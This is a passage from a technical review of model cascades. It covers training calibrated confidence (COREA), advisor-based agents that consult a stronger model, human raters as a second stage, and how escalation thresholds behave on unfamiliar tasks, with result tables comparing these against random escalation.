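Random escalation gives $G(e) = e$ and a score of 0.5. The calibrated cascade scored about 0.70 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 0.66 to 0.69 on short Python programs, and 0.75 to 0.76 on school arithmetic. Random escalation is the right baseline, and these scores show that an 8-billion-parameter model's token probabilities can make a cascade clearly better than chance. The cascade also did better than a separately trained router, which chooses between the two models from the question alone.

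### Training the confidence that triggers escalation

If a model's stated confidence is too poor to use, a developer can try to improve it through training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. Their system, COREA, uses Qwen2.5-7B as the small model and Qwen2.5-32B as the larger one. The small model reasons step by step, then writes an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

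The training uses reinforcement learning on 16,000 mathematics problems. The model answers each problem eight times, and the researchers take the share of right answers, $\hat{p}$, as its true chance of success. Each answer with stated confidence $c$ then earns

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} - |\hat{p} - c|.$$

The last term is highest when the stated confidence equals $\hat{p}$. It matters that $\hat{p}$ is an average over eight answers. If the penalty compared $c$ with a single result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, its expected value for a model with success rate $p$ would be

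$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + c(1-2p).$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so the lowest penalty always comes from stating 0 or 1, never anything in between. (A version with single results still worked fairly well in practice, with an AUROC of 0.68.)

Before training, nearly all the model's confidence scores were close to 1, and its AUROC averaged 0.50 over six datasets. Training for accuracy alone raised accuracy from 53% to 67% but left the AUROC at 0.50. Training with the confidence reward did not sacrifice accuracy, which rose to 68%. It also raised the AUROC to 0.72 and reduced expected calibration error from 0.45 to 0.12.

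A probe on the internal activations of the model trained only for accuracy also reached an AUROC of 0.72. The information was apparently present in the model but not reflected in the number it wrote, which supports the "readout failure" explanation discussed earlier. A copy of the model that predicted success from the question alone reached only 0.56, so most of the useful information appeared while the model was working on the problem.

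COREA escalated a question whenever the small model's confidence was below the larger model's average accuracy. The paper compares COREA with other cascades but not with random escalation, though its results for each dataset make that comparison possible.

| Dataset | Small alone | Larger alone | Escalated | Random escalation | COREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath500 | 56.6% | 69.0% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
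| Math500 | 72.4% | 81.2% | 43.1% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.3% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.5% | 47.0% | 65.6% | 43.4% | 44.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 34.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.9% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

Trained confidence clearly helped on four of the six datasets. It helped very little on OlympiadBench and not at all on GPQA, the two datasets where the small model was weakest. GPQA was harder and also less familiar, since the training included no science questions.

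The savings were modest, at 7% on DeepMath500, 17% on the non-mathematical questions and 22% on the other mathematics. This is partly because the larger model has fewer than five times as many parameters as the smaller one, and partly because escalated questions take longer to answer. On DeepMath500, COREA escalated 60% of the questions, but answering these with the larger model cost 68% as much as using it for the whole set. On OlympiadBench, COREA cost only 0.4% less than using the larger model for everything.

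COREA did worse when Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced the 7-billion-parameter model as its first stage. It scored 55.7% on DeepMath500, while random escalation at the same rate would have scored about 53.3%. It closed 69% of the gap by escalating 63% of the questions, whereas the larger version closed 88% by escalating 60%. Zhang and colleagues report that the smaller model tended to be overconfident on problems beyond its ability. Its training was also less stable, and they stopped at step 30 of 150 because the model later began to state a confidence of 0 for most answers. The comparison fits the idea that smaller models are worse at recognizing their limits, but better training settings might narrow the difference.

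### Agents that ask a stronger model for advice

In long tasks, a system can consult a larger model partway through instead of handing over the whole job. In the "advisor strategy" that Anthropic described in April 2026, a cheaper model does the work and decides when to request guidance from a stronger one, so the strategy relies on the cheaper model to recognize when it needs help.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich independently tested this idea with two commercial Google models. Gemini 3 Flash did the work with little reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at length before giving advice. The researchers ran them in Magentic-One, an open framework for agents, so the results don't show how well Anthropic's own version works. The tasks were repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service for a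 telecom company ($\tau^2$-bench). The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| When the system consults the stronger model | Consultations per software task | Software | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| When the system's own coordinating agent decides | 0.41 | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At random points | 2.53 | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
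| By fixed rules | 2.75 | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| By a learned policy | 2.78 | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Stronger model does all the work | n/a | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

The coordinating agent, which apparently ran on the cheaper model, requested advice in fewer than half of the software tasks on average, although it failed most of them without help. Depending on the benchmark, 64% to 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work.

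The model still chose when to ask for advice better than chance. Consulting 0.41 times per software task helped it about as much as consulting 2.53 times at random, at a slightly lower cost. It seems to have recognised some good moments to ask and missed many others. A developer could get better results by making the model ask more often, as the fixed rules did by calling for advice near the start and end of a task and when progress stalled.

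The learned policy decides when to consult using only the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error message, and whether the system has already asked for advice. It does not use the model's assessment of itself. These three factors give 24 possible situations, and the policy learned from the results of earlier tasks which ones justify a consultation. It consulted in only 4 to 9 of them. On software and customer service tasks, it beat every other way of timing advice at a similar number of consultations, but on the more varied command-line tasks it only matched the fixed rules. It also needs training tasks similar to those it will be used on.

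The smaller model may ignore advice even when it comes at the right time. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures on software tasks under the learned policy. This problem can't arise in an ordinary cascade, because the larger model's answer replaces the smaller model's.

Sowietzki and colleagues also tested AutoMix, a cascade in which the small model checks its finished work and passes the whole task to a stronger model if the check fails. On the software tasks, AutoMix succeeded 52.0% of the time and cost \$59.68, while the stronger model alone succeeded 62.0% of the time and cost \$45.90. A failed attempt, a check and a full second attempt can together cost more than starting with the stronger model.

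### A person as the second stage

The same arithmetic applies when a person takes the escalated cases, but the escalation rate matters more because people's time is limited. Automated essay scoring has worked this way for years. Burleigh describes a commercial system that sends low-confidence essays to human raters, and cites work on short answers in which this approach removed serious scoring errors on about half of the test data.

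In Burleigh's data, people would have been a more accurate second stage than the larger models. The three experts split on 213 of the 2,100 decisions, so the average expert disagreed with the majority on 71, or 3.4%. Opus disagreed with the majority on 7.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's vote counts towards the majority. A person would have had to judge 139 decisions at Haiku's threshold and 990 at GPT-5.4-nano's.

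### Confident errors and unfamiliar tasks

A cascade cannot correct an error that the small model makes with high confidence, because the system never escalates it. Such errors can be common. In Burleigh's study, more than half of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors had its highest confidence. Its three confidence values worked much like a yes-or-no flag, for which AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The model made about 220 errors and escalated 263 decisions, so an AUROC of 0.678 means that it flagged roughly 44% of its errors and 9% of its right answers.

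A developer who reviews only the escalated cases won't find the errors a smaller model makes confidently. Sending a random sample of its confident answers to a stronger model or a person would at least show how common these errors are.

Thresholds can also fail on new tasks. Shen found that thresholds chosen on one test let through too many errors on another. Results from Chuang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They chose thresholds for each model on 13 datasets and applied them to a 14th, and the results closely matched those from thresholds chosen on the 14th itself. They conclude that a developer can set up a cascade without any data from the new task.

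Both studies carried thresholds over to new data, but Chuang and colleagues chose theirs to escalate a given share of the questions, while Shen chose them to limit the error rate. Chuang and colleagues found that a model's confidence scores have nearly the same distribution on every dataset, so a threshold escalates about the same share of questions on each. But that also means that confidence hardly falls when a dataset is harder.

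Suppose a threshold always escalates 30 of 100 questions, and the model is less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. On an easy dataset with 10 errors, the system escalates all 10, along with 20 right answers. On a hard dataset with 50 errors, it escalates only 30 of them, so 20 of the 70 answers it keeps (29%) are wrong. A developer can use old data to predict the bill on a new task, but not the error rate. Shen's certificate for deferral thresholds limits the error rate, but only on questions like those used for calibration.

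The ranking can also get worse under unfamiliar conditions. Hao and colleagues tested a cascade of two image classifiers on damaged pictures. Its score for choosing which pictures to escalate was 0.80 on the original pictures and 0.54 in the heaviest fog, where random escalation would have scored 0.5.
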